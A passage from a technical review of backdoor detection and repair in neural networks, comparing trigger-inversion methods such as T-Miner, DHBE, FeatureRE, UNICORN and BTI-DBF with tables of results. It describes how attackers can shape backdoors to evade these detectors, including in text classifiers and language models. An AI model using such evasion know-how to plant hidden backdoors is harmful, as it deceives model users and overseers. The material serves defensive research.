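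They tried two attacks meant to defeat SmoothInv. In the first, the trigger was a 10 by 10 patch of Gaussian noise, which the diffusion model removed along with the added noise. The attacker's success rate on the denoised model fell to zero. Without the diffusion model, SmoothInv still recovered patterns that succeeded 65% of the time when the size of the change was limited to 10, and 91% when it was limited to 20. A defender can therefore counter this attack, but only by allowing a larger change than in the main experiments.

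The second attack trained the model to label triggered images correctly once noise was added. This reduced the nine-pixel trigger's success rate from 94.9% to 59.6% on the smoothed model and from 99.3% to 92.6% on the original model. SmoothInv's patterns still succeeded 88.8% of the time. The same training cut the single-pixel trigger's success on ordinary images to 45.8%, so hiding the backdoor from smoothing also made it less useful to the attacker. All these triggers were patches, and SmoothInv doesn't work for backdoors that warp the image or apply a filter.

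### T-Miner: random text instead of clean text

Text classifiers pose a different problem because words are discrete, so a search can't change a word slightly as it can a pixel. T-Miner trains a generator to rewrite word sequences so that the classifier assigns them to another class, and then examines the words the generator added. During training, the generator passes the classifier a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of a chosen word, which lets gradients flow back through the classifier.

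The inputs are sequences of 15 words drawn at random from the classifier's vocabulary. The generator first learns to reproduce 100,000 such sequences. Then Azizi and colleagues connect it to the suspect model and train it on 5,000 sequences that the model has labelled, using the loss

L = L_R + 0.5 L_C + 0.03 L_div

L_R keeps the output close to the input, and L_C is the cross-entropy for the target class. L_div measures the entropy of the added words across a batch, and reducing it pushes the generator to add the same words to every input. Without L_div, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models. MESA instead rewards high entropy, because it is designed to cover all working triggers, whereas T-Miner has to find only one.

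The trained generator rewrites 1,000 random sequences, and the words it adds become candidate triggers. T-Miner makes more candidates by replacing each added word with one of the generator's five most probable choices at that position. It keeps the candidates that change the label of at least 60% of 200 random sequences. Universal perturbations can also pass this filter, so T-Miner then compares the classifier's internal response to each candidate with its responses to 1,000 random phrases of the same class. It clusters these responses and flags the model if any candidate lies outside the clusters.

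Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models across five tasks, including restaurant reviews and hate speech. It detected every backdoor and wrongly flagged three clean models, for an accuracy of 99.4%. The paper reports 98.75%, which is the share of clean models correctly identified as clean. All three false alarms came from restaurant reviews, where phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal" worked like triggers because the words were very common in positive reviews.

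The random text was a reasonable substitute for real text in these tests. Candidates that changed the label of 60% of random sequences also changed the label of 52% to 97% of real ones, depending on the task. T-Miner usually found only part of the trigger. It recovered at least one trigger word in every backdoored model, but it recovered the whole phrase in only two of the 60 models with three-word triggers and in none of those with four-word triggers. Testing a model took about 14 minutes, after 57 minutes of pre-training that the defender does only once for each vocabulary.

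Azizi and colleagues also attacked their own method. T-Miner still detected the backdoors when they scattered the trigger words through the text, planted ten triggers at once, or trained the classifier so that its internal response to the trigger looked ordinary. But it missed 25 of 150 models whose triggers were built from the most common words in the training data. In 63 of the 125 models it detected, the generator had found no trigger word, and T-Miner had flagged some other universal perturbation. These detections show that something is wrong with the model but give the defender little help in finding the trigger.

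### DHBE: repair with two generators

Yan and colleagues start from a model that another test has already flagged and try to remove the backdoor without any data. Their method trains a copy of the model, the student S, to match the outputs of the original T while becoming insensitive to small patches. One generator, G, produces images on which the two models disagree. Another, G_p, produces patches that change the student's output as much as possible. The student tries to minimise

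E‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + λ E‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁

where x comes from G, p comes from G_p, and λ is 0.1. Suppose the original's logits for an image are 4, 2 and 1, and the student's are 3, 2 and 1.5. The first term is 1.5. If a patch changes the student's logits to 1, 2 and 5.5, the second term is 6 before weighting and 0.6 after it, for a total loss of 2.1. Training the student lowers this loss, while G tries to increase the first term and G_p the second. Unlike DeepInspect, DHBE is a real contest between networks, as in a GAN.

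Copying alone doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. When Yan and colleagues trained students without the patches, the attacker's trigger still succeeded 50% of the time on average and up to 98% of the time in some models. They compared the full method, DHBE, with two repair methods that were given 1,000 clean images and the target class. The middle columns are averages over nine backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The last column gives results for only the three BadNets models when the attacker stamped the trigger nine times on each image.

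| Repair | Clean images | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Success rate with nine triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.95% | 87.31% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 93.43% | 19.66% | 72.12% |
| MESA | 1,000 | 94.19% | 0.27% | 11.63% |
| DHBE | 0 | 94.27% | 1.59% | 1.20% |

DHBE did almost as well as MESA against a single trigger and better against nine copies of it. The nine-copy test is useful because a repair can weaken the model's response to a trigger without removing it, so several copies may still activate the backdoor. On face recognition, however, a 3 by 3 trigger still succeeded 6.49% of the time after DHBE and never after MESA. A defender who has 1,000 clean images and knows the target class therefore has little reason to prefer DHBE for small triggers.

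It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty on patches, because the success rate in one model still fell from 100% to 8.9% with λ at zero. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to the patched images, which still passed through the student during training and changed the averages that its normalisation layers use. The whole procedure takes about six hours on one graphics card. It assumes that the attacker's trigger changes the image only slightly in total, and the main experiments used patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels. The trigger generator might also help detect backdoors, but Yan and colleagues used it only for repair.

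### B3D and AEVA: searching with queries

B3D, by Dong and colleagues, needs only queries and estimates gradients from random changes, with a method called natural evolution strategies. In a simple version for the pattern p, the gradient is approximately

(1/kσ) Σ_j L(p + σε_j) ε_j

where L is the loss, the ε_j are k random patterns and σ sets the size of the changes. If adding a random pattern raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3 and subtracting it lowers the loss to 1.7, the search moves in the direction of subtraction. With B3D's 100 variations per step and 32 reference images, for example, one step would take 3,200 queries. It then looks for an unusually small trigger, as Neural Cleanse does.

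B3D requires confidence scores, but some services return only a label. Guo and colleagues designed AEVA for these services. A small change to an image usually leaves its label the same, so most queries give no information about the gradient's direction. Near the boundary between two classes, some small changes flip the label and others don't, and averaging over many random changes gives an estimate of the gradient. But searching for a trigger this way would require every stamped image to be near that boundary, which is hard to arrange.

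AEVA therefore drops the mask and looks for a perturbation μ to add to the images. Stamping a trigger also removes the pixels underneath, but Guo and colleagues prove that leaving out this removal changes the loss by at most a constant times the number of pixels in the mask. Solving the easier problem should give a similar answer if the trigger is small. However, the bound is useful only if the constant is small too. The constant depends on how steeply the loss can change, and in a backdoored model the loss may change very steeply.

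They also proved that, in a linear model trained on enough poisoned examples, almost all of μ for the target class lies inside the trigger's area. A deep network is not linear, so they tested whether this also holds in a CIFAR-10 model with a 4 by 4 trigger. They scaled each perturbation so that its absolute values summed to 1 and recorded the largest value, or peak. Perturbations for the target class often had much higher peaks than those for other classes, but about 47% of the peaks fell within the range of the uninfected classes.

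To deal with this overlap, AEVA computes several perturbations for each class and keeps the highest peak. If each perturbation independently had a 47% chance of falling within the ordinary range, five would all do so 2.3% of the time, and ten would 0.05% of the time. AEVA then uses the median-deviation test to find a class with an unusually high peak. Guo and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 86.7% across their tasks, similar to two methods that use the model's weights. AEVA depends on the trigger being small, because a faint pattern spread over the whole image would not produce a peak.

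### DeBackdoor: searching through known kinds of trigger

DeBackdoor also works without gradients, but it searches only for kinds of trigger that the defender specifies in advance. These include patches, patterns blended into the whole image, filters and warping. The search can change a patch's position, shape, size or pixels. Popovic and colleagues use simulated annealing, which starts from a random trigger, repeatedly tries a small change, and keeps the change if it improves the result. Early in the search, it also often keeps changes that make the result worse, which helps it escape from poor solutions, but it rarely does so later.

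The result they try to improve is a smooth version of the attack success rate, which gives credit for progress before an image changes its label. For each image, let δ be the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The smooth rate over b images is

cASR = (1/b) Σ 1/(1 + exp(−λδ))

With λ at 10, an image that narrowly misses the target label (δ = −0.2) counts as 0.12, and one that narrowly reaches it (δ = 0.2) counts as 0.88. DeBackdoor flags a model when the best trigger for any class has a rate above 95%, a fixed cutoff like MESA's.

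The published settings don't fit this formula. Popovic and colleagues report that λ = 0.6 worked best, but δ can't exceed 1, so the highest possible rate would be 65% and no model could reach the 95% cutoff, which requires a λ of at least 2.9. Their program may use logits instead of probabilities, in which case the defender would need access to the logits.

Popovic and colleagues found that 32 clean images and 10,000 search steps were enough. The resulting 320,000 or more model evaluations per class took about a minute on a graphics card for a CIFAR-10 model, but could be expensive through a paid service. On 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, DeBackdoor separated backdoored from clean models perfectly except for patches on MNIST, where a backdoored model had a 0.9 chance of scoring higher than a clean one. These patches were as large as 10 by 10 pixels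 on 28-by-28 images, enough to redraw a digit, and the search could turn other digits into an 8 even in clean models.

DeBackdoor did better than B3D and AEVA on the challenge models, by the widest margin on backdoors that warp the image. On those, AEVA did about as well as guessing, and B3D beat guessing only on MNIST. This comparison favours DeBackdoor because its templates included warping, while the other two methods search for patches. DeBackdoor also found backdoors that work on only one source class, but it missed about a quarter of those with blended or filter triggers on traffic signs.

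Perfectly separating backdoored from clean models doesn't guarantee the right verdict on a single model, which is all the defender has in this scenario. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise tailored to each image, average rates ranged from 59% to 99% for backdoored models, depending on the dataset and labels, and from 10% to 16% for clean ones. A cutoff between 16% and 59% would work, but the standard 95% would miss many backdoored models. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the cutoff when no template fits the attack exactly, but a defender with one model doesn't know when that is the case.

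### Backdoors that the owner planted

A developer can also plant a backdoor as a watermark to prove ownership of a model. The developer trains the model to give a particular answer to images with a secret pattern. If a suspected copy gives the same answer to those images, this is evidence that someone stole the model. Popovic and colleagues point out that such a watermark behaves exactly like a backdoor and that DeBackdoor may flag it.

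Generators can also find watermarks. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and Remove Watermark in Deep Neural Networks via Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a GAN and a few clean images to recover watermark patterns, then retrained the models to remove the watermarks. They treat this as an attack on the model's owner, although the steps are much the same as in DeepInspect or MESA. A positive backdoor test therefore doesn't prove malice, and a buyer who repairs a flagged model may be erasing the developer's proof of ownership.

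## Generators that transform the whole image, 2022 to 2026

Some backdoor attacks alter the whole image or vary the trigger from image to image, instead of stamping on a fixed pattern. WaNet, a 2021 attack, bends the whole picture slightly. Filter attacks recolour it in the style of an Instagram filter. Input-aware attacks use a generator to draw a different trigger for every image. Since 2022, several groups have responded by training networks that can alter an entire image.

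### Why the size of the change stops helping

A filter can fade a picture by turning every pixel value v into 0.7v + 0.2. Neural Cleanse can express this filter as a stamp with an opacity of 0.3 at every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, the stamp's mask has a size of about 307, compared with 9 for a solid 3-by-3-pixel patch.

Suppose the smallest working masks for a model's uninfected classes have sizes between 46 and 60. If the attacker used the patch, a mask of size 9 or less works for the target class, so that class stands out. If the attacker used the filter, the backdoor guarantees only that some mask of size 307 or less works. The search will then probably find some other pattern for the target class, about as large as those for the other classes.

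A warp can't be written as a stamp, because no fixed pattern reproduces its effect on every image. Where brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.8 across an edge, shifting the picture by half a pixel might raise a pixel on the dark side to 0.5. In a second picture, the same pixel may lie on the bright side of an edge and fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and in an area of even colour it doesn't change. GangSweep's masks can differ between images, but its persistence test checks for masks that also work on other images, and an input-aware trigger doesn't have to.

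### FeatureRE: constraining the internal features

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for a constraint inside the model instead. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the suspect model at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into a long list of numbers called features, and the second part, B, turns the features into logits.

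A trigger works whatever else is in the image, so some features should take nearly the same values in every triggered image and determine the label regardless of the other features. Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor. Most triggered images had similar values in the features most closely tied to the backdoor, while clean images did not.

FeatureRE searches for a group of features that behaves this way. A mask m marks the group and t holds its values. If a clean image has the features a, overwriting the group gives

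(1 − m)a + mt

For example, if a is (2, 5, 1, 7), the mask selects only the last feature and t is 9 there, the result is (2, 5, 1, 9). For a candidate class y, the method minimises

loss(y, B((1 − m)a + mt))

The values in t have to come from images, so a generator F alters the clean images, and t is the average of the masked features of the altered images, A(F(x)). F is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it while carrying fine detail across from the early layers. F outputs the whole altered image, so it can recolour or bend a picture as well as add a patch.

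The search has three limits. The mean squared difference between the altered image F(x) and the original x may be at most 0.15, the standard deviation of the masked features across altered images may be at most 0.25, and the mask m may cover at most 5% of the features. Training alternates between updating F and updating m, and adds a penalty for a limit only while the current solution breaks it.

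The first limit still restricts size, but it suits both kinds of trigger. The program applies it to the mean squared difference between pixel values divided by their standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. A limit of 0.15 therefore lets every value change by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also allows a 3 by 3 patch that changes its pixels by 0.5, because the mean squared difference is then only about 0.05. FeatureRE doesn't compare these differences between classes, so it can still find a target class with a whole-image trigger. In a test with input-aware triggers, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.35 increased the number of detected backdoors from 18 to 20 out of 20, but also increased false alarms from none to three out of 20.

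FeatureRE flags a model if overwriting the features produces the candidate label more than 80% of the time. This threshold applies to the success rate of the overwritten features, not of the images that F generates. The program also uses a separate published method to tell planted backdoors from universal perturbations, so the reported error rates are for the two methods combined.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored models for each attack and 20 clean ones. K-arm, one of the earlier methods, speeds up a trigger search by concentrating on the most promising classes. The table shows how many models each method flagged.

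| Models (20 of each) | ABS | DeepInspect | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour filter | 13 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware trigger | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

DeepInspect detected every model with a patch trigger but only 21 of the 60 models with other triggers, while FeatureRE detected 55 of those 60. A generator that can only add a fixed set of patterns to an image is evidently not enough to detect these other triggers reliably. On smaller sets of digit and traffic-sign models with warp triggers, FeatureRE detected 17 of 20 models and DeepInspect detected nine.

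The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. FeatureRE had one false alarm for each attack, which suggests that the same 20 clean models were used in every comparison. One error in 20 is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 25%.

The method needs 10 clean images per class, and its accuracy fell noticeably with fewer. Testing a CIFAR-10 model took 531 seconds on average. Testing a model for a 200-class subset of ImageNet took an average of 8,935 seconds, or about two and a half hours, even with K-arm's shortcut.

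FeatureRE can also repair a model without retraining it, by reversing the sign of the features in the recovered mask. Across five sets of models with warp, filter and input-aware triggers, this reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The mask has to be large enough, because a warp trigger still worked 58% of the time when the mask covered only 1% of the features.

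### UNICORN: finding a space where the trigger is small

A trigger that covers the whole image may be small in another representation. For example, the SIG attack adds faint wavy stripes that change nearly every pixel. A Fourier transform describes the image as a sum of waves, and the stripes affect only one frequency in that sum. A small mask over that frequency could express the trigger, and the inverse transform would turn the result back into an image.

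Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, built a search around this idea. They define a triggered image as

F(x) = Q((1 − m)P(x) + mt)

P converts the image to another representation, the mask m and pattern t change part of that representation, and Q converts the result back to pixels. For an ordinary patch, P and Q can leave the image as it is, and the formula reduces to Neural Cleanse's stamp. The defender doesn't know which representation suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN uses U-Nets for P and Q and trains them together with m and t.

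The main objective is to make the suspect model assign F(x) to the candidate class. Four constraints restrict the solution:

- Q(P(x)) must be close to x. Without this requirement, the two networks could add the trigger themselves, and the mask would have no purpose.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The altered image must score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures.
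- A small group of internal features from the altered image must produce the target label even when the remaining features come from a different clean image.

The last constraint resembles FeatureRE's. In a test with eight attacks on one type of network, removing the constraint cut the recovered triggers' average success rate on new images from 94% to about 65%. Two U-Nets can change an image in many ways that fool the model on the images used for the search, and this constraint favours changes that work like a backdoor. But it isn't sufficient by itself. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, detection accuracy on filter triggers rose only from 52.5% to 55%.

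UNICORN uses 10 clean images per class. Its tests covered eight attacks: a patch, a blended picture, SIG's stripes, three Instagram filters, WaNet's warp and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image. Across nine network designs on CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet subset, the recovered triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average.

UNICORN flags a model as backdoored if the recovered trigger for any class succeeds more than 90% of the time. The table gives the number of CIFAR-10 models flagged, out of 20 per column.

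| Method | Patch | Filter | Warp | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| TopoTrigger | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

These results support the argument about size. Neural Cleanse found 19 of 20 patches, but it flagged models with filter triggers only slightly more often than clean ones. UNICORN found nearly as many patches and also detected the other triggers. Its main drawback is that a test took 2.7 times as long as with Neural Cleanse.

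### BTI-DBF: starting from the benign features

FeatureRE and UNICORN both have to run a search for each possible target class. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by first identifying the features that the model uses for ordinary images. A defender has clean images with correct labels, so this step requires no guess about the trigger or the target.

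The method, BTI-DBF, also splits the model into a part A that computes features and a part B that classifies them. A mask m gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and the first step minimises

loss(y, B(m·A(x))) − loss(y, B((1 − m)·A(x)))

over the clean images x with their correct labels y. The features that m keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, while the remaining ones should lead to a wrong answer. BTI-DBF treats the first group as benign and the second as possible backdoor features.

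The second step trains a U-Net, G, which takes a clean image and outputs a complete altered image. It minimises

‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖

with a limit on the distance between x and G(x). If an alteration changes the benign features by 0.2 and the others by 3, the loss is −2.8. The generator therefore learns to leave the benign features alone and change the rest as much as possible.

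Neither formula includes a target class, so one generator is enough for the whole model. The defender then classifies the altered images, and the most common label is the suspected target. On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN took. But it used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, which is 25 times as many as FeatureRE or UNICORN used.

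For each attack, Xu and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target classes, then ran every method five times on each model. The table shows the percentage of runs that identified the correct target.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Patch with correct training labels | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
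| Warp (WaNet) | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware trigger | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. BTI-DBF clearly did best, but every model in the table had a backdoor, so the results don't show how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones. Even a clean model will have some label that is most common. A defender would need a further rule, such as a minimum share of images with that label, and would need to measure how often clean models meet it.

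The results for FeatureRE are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues detected 18 of 20 warp backdoors and 19 of 20 input-aware ones, whereas Xu and colleagues obtained the correct target in about a fifth of their runs. Part of the gap may come from how success was measured. FeatureRE's verdict is based on overwritten features, and the images from its generator may not set off the backdoor when the model classifies them normally. That explanation doesn't fit UNICORN on BppAttack, since UNICORN's recovered triggers had succeeded 99% of the time as images in a similar CIFAR-10 network. A shortage of clean data is also unlikely to be the cause, because the baselines could use the same 5% of the training set. Differences in the attacks or the tuning are still possible explanations.

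*BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the mask in BTI-DBF's first step, so the optimisation can fill it with ones. The model then classifies the clean images with all its features, which keeps the first loss low. The second loss comes from features that are all zero, and for ten equally common classes it can't average less than log 10, or about 2.3. The first loss minus the second is therefore well below zero, although the mask has separated nothing. In the second step, 1 − m is zero everywhere, and the generator can reach the minimum by returning each image unchanged. *BAN* replaces the first step with its own way of separating the features and reports that this solves the problem.

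A generator can also find the target class without recovering the attacker's trigger. *REFINE* (2025) ran BTI-DBF on two CIFAR-10 models and recovered the BadNets patch, but the result for the blended picture differed greatly from the original. For the dense pattern used in *Checkerboard* (2026), the model assigned BTI-DBF's altered images almost evenly across the classes, so the method did not reveal the target class either.

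Xu and colleagues used BTI-DBF to repair models by retraining each one on the altered images with correct labels. The attack success rate fell below 10% for all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and accuracy fell by less than five points. The program alternated between updating the generator and repairing the model. After a single round, the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 still worked 21.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% after the full procedure. FeatureRE's sign reversal, which had worked well in its own tests, left BppAttack with a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10.

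### What remains of the GAN

All three methods keep DeepInspect's central idea of holding the suspect model fixed and using its gradients to train another network. Wang, Mei and colleagues cite DeepInspect when they explain why FeatureRE uses a neural network for the trigger. The defender still needs the model's weights and features, so none of the three works through an interface that returns only predictions.

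These papers no longer describe the suspect model as a discriminator or the search as a game, a description that didn't fit DeepInspect either. Their generators also no longer take random noise as input. Each network takes an image and returns one altered version of it, so variety comes only from the images. To get several triggers for the same image, as MESA provides, a defender would have to train again or add a random input.

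Wang, Mei and colleagues note that several attacks already train a generative network together with the victim model. They take the stability of that training as a sign that defenders can optimise generators too.

### Physical objects, image-text models and single inputs

Other research covers other kinds of triggers and models, mostly without training a generator. In face recognition, an attacker might use a trigger that anyone can wear, such as a particular pair of sunglasses or a hat. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2021) searches for such objects in two stages, neither of which uses a generative model. The first stage adjusts the pixels of an additive pattern, with penalties on its total size and number of edges. The second compares this pattern with pictures of real accessories, finds the best position and scale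 for each one, and pastes the accessory on clean faces to test whether the model gives the target label.

With 200 clean images and a known target class, the method ranked the correct object type and colour among its top five candidates for 74% of 50 backdoored models. Trying the objects at many positions without the first stage did so for 56%. When the trigger combined two objects, the rates were 20% with the first stage and zero without it, although the recovered combinations still caused misclassification 89% of the time.

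Detection worked less well. At the chosen cutoff, the test flagged 94% of backdoored models but also half of the clean ones. If one model in 20 had a backdoor, only about 9% of the flagged models would be backdoored. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal backdoors that nobody planted, such as a model that associates a certain hat with one person. That could be useful to know, but it doesn't help a buyer decide whether the supplier tampered with the model. The sample also included only ten clean and ten backdoored networks.

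Models that connect images with text have no fixed list of classes to search. CLIP, the best-known example, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and places matching pairs close together. A backdoor can move every triggered picture towards a caption of the attacker's choice. *InverTune* (2025) recovers the trigger by optimising a mask and a pattern in this embedding space with four loss terms. Because its inversion step optimises them directly, it appears closer to Neural Cleanse than to the methods with generators. According to the paper, the approach can also reconstruct changes to the whole image. A single mask and pattern can represent a uniform tint but can only approximate a warp.

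Two earlier methods searched for triggers in models that output embeddings instead of labels. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) found that triggers recovered from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean ones, so comparing trigger sizes still worked when the planted trigger was a white square. UNICORN needed one reference picture per suspected target, and the triggers it recovered succeeded 97% of the time, but this test covered only an encoder with a known backdoor.

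The most recent work, *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026), uses a generative model for a different task. It presents TRIM, which examines each image as it arrives and needs only the classifier's predictions. TRIM divides the image into regions and fills in one at a time with plausible content. If the label changes, it treats the region as a possible trigger and removes it. For large images, TRIM fills the regions using Stable Diffusion, a ready-made image generator that has never trained against the suspect classifier. For small images, it uses a conventional algorithm that copies colours from neighbouring pixels.

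TRIM reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to 3.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. It was weakest against input-aware triggers, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. The main experiments were narrower than the paper's title suggests, with triggers of 3 by 3 and 7 by 7 pixels and no warps or colour filters. TRIM also ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, to avoid erasing the main object, and a trigger that changes the whole picture has no separate region to remove. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method therefore solves a different problem from FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF. It protects a model in use without needing clean data or the model's weights, but a buyer can't use it to check in advance whether the model has a backdoor.

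### Why language models need other searches

Wang, Mei and colleagues left text models to future work. The image generators described here don't carry over to them directly, because a word can't be changed slightly. Gradient descent can adjust the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the result usually doesn't match any real word, so it can't be typed into a prompt. Trying every sequence of words is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 1.25 × 10^14 sequences of three. T-Miner got around this for text classifiers, which have a short list of labels, but the target of a backdoor in a large language model may be any sentence. BAIT (2025), a scanner for such models, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Language models write one word after another, so if an attacker has trained one to produce a fixed sentence, the opening words may be enough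 to make the rest unusually probable, even without the trigger.

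## Independent tests and attackers who know the detector, 2020 to 2026

Most of the results so far come from a method's inventors or from researchers who used it as a baseline for something newer. Inventors know how to tune their method and can choose attacks that suit it, while rivals have little reason to tune a baseline well. Fewer tests come from people with no detector of their own in the comparison. Pang and colleagues ran one with TrojanZoo, the platform whose package includes a version of DeepInspect.

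### TrojanZoo's results

TrojanZoo combines eight attacks and 14 defences in one program, so they can all run under the same conditions. Five of the defences inspect a finished model: Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, TABOR, ABS and NeuronInspect, which examines heatmaps that explain the model's predictions. Pang and colleagues trained ten tampered models for each attack and setting and recorded the anomaly index of the true target class. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-10, where the usual trigger was 3 by 3 pixels.

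| Attack | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | TABOR | NeuronInspect | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 0.54 | 3.26 | 1.28 | 3.02 |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 | 0.46 | 2.49 | 0.59 | 4.16 |
| Reflection of another image | 2.48 | 0.39 | 2.32 | 0.78 | 4.10 |
| Trigger at a random position | 2.44 | 0.29 | 2.15 | 1.11 | 15.55 |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 0.21 | 2.01 | 0.86 | 2.88 |
| Module added to the network (ESB) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.71 | – |
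| ABE | 2.67 | 0.76 | 2.44 | 0.41 | 8.45 |
| IMC | 1.66 | 0.26 | 1.89 | 0.52 | 3.15 |

With the usual anomaly index cutoff of 2, Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected six of the eight attacks on average, ABS detected all seven that it can handle, and DeepInspect detected none. DeepInspect's scores for the true target were well below the cutoff, and for seven of the eight attacks they were below 0.67. By the definition of the index, half of a model's classes score 0.67 or less, so the target usually didn't stand out from the other classes.

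The recovered triggers partly matched the real ones. For BadNets, DeepInspect's average trigger had a size of 9.65, close to the true size of 9. Its overlap with the attacker's trigger was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same pixels. Two nine-pixel triggers with that overlap would share between three and four pixels. Neural Cleanse found a smaller trigger (4.98) with an overlap of 0.55.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the FeatureRE tests, in which DeepInspect flagged all 20 CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger and only two of 20 clean ones. The data were the same and the triggers similar, so the gap probably comes from differences between the two implementations. TrojanZoo's settings specify 20 training passes per label, which suggests that its version trains for each class separately instead of sharing the work across classes. That version also took 410 seconds per model, compared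 with 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, whereas Chen and colleagues had found Neural Cleanse faster on small models. The TrojanZoo figures are therefore better evidence about this version of DeepInspect than about the idea behind it, though this is the version a defender gets by downloading the package.

Pang and colleagues planned to measure false alarms in their comparison by the highest index in a clean model, but their results table has scores only for tampered models, so a detector that gave every model a high score would look excellent in it.

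### What larger test sets add

The TrojAI competition, run by the US agencies IARPA and NIST, provides far more models. Pang and colleagues report over 10,000, for text as well as images. The organisers don't tell entrants which attacks they used, so they can't tune a detector to a known trigger.

A perfect score on a small sample of models is weak evidence. At 95% confidence, DeepInspect's five detections out of five are consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. With 80 out of 80, the limit falls to 3.7%, and with 1,000 out of 1,000 it is 0.3%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on clean models. With enough clean models, testers can also choose a cutoff from the models' actual scores, instead of assuming a normal distribution and using a cutoff of 2.

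*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entries used trigger inversion in nine of 11 TrojAI rounds and weight analysis in the other two. This is good evidence for searching for triggers, but not for using a generator to do it. TopoTrigger, described in the programme's final report, uses ordinary gradient descent instead.

Because the attacks in a competition of this kind are secret, it is difficult to work out why a detector missed a particular model. The models are also fixed in advance, so they can't include a backdoor that someone designed after reading about the detector. Such an attacker will look for an assumption to break, and the methods in this report share several assumptions.

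### Several targets and restricted sources

The outlier tests in Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and GangSweep assume that most classes are untouched. An attacker can violate this assumption by planting backdoors for many classes, as in the MNIST model with seven targets that DeepInspect missed. BTI-DBF has a similar problem with several targets because it looks for the single most common label. MESA, FeatureRE and UNICORN compare each class with a fixed cutoff, so they don't need most classes to be untouched.

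Most of these methods also assume that the trigger works on images from every source class, because they average the loss over all reference images. If a trigger works only on images from one class out of ten and the reference set is balanced, the attacker's own trigger changes the label of only a tenth of the images. It would fail any test that requires a success rate of 80% or 90%, and the optimiser would be unlikely to find it.

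Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, tested GangSweep, Neural Cleanse and MESA on backdoors that break these and other assumptions. The table gives the share of infected classes that each method identified, including their own detector, Isolate Trigger. PubFig is a set of photographs of 83 celebrities.

| Backdoor | Dataset | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA | Isolate Trigger |
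|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Small patch | GTSRB | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Two triggers with different targets | MNIST | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stripes across the whole image | MNIST | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Stripes across the whole image | GTSRB | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Coloured square over the face (CASSOCK) | PubFig | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
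| A smile (HCB) | PubFig | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

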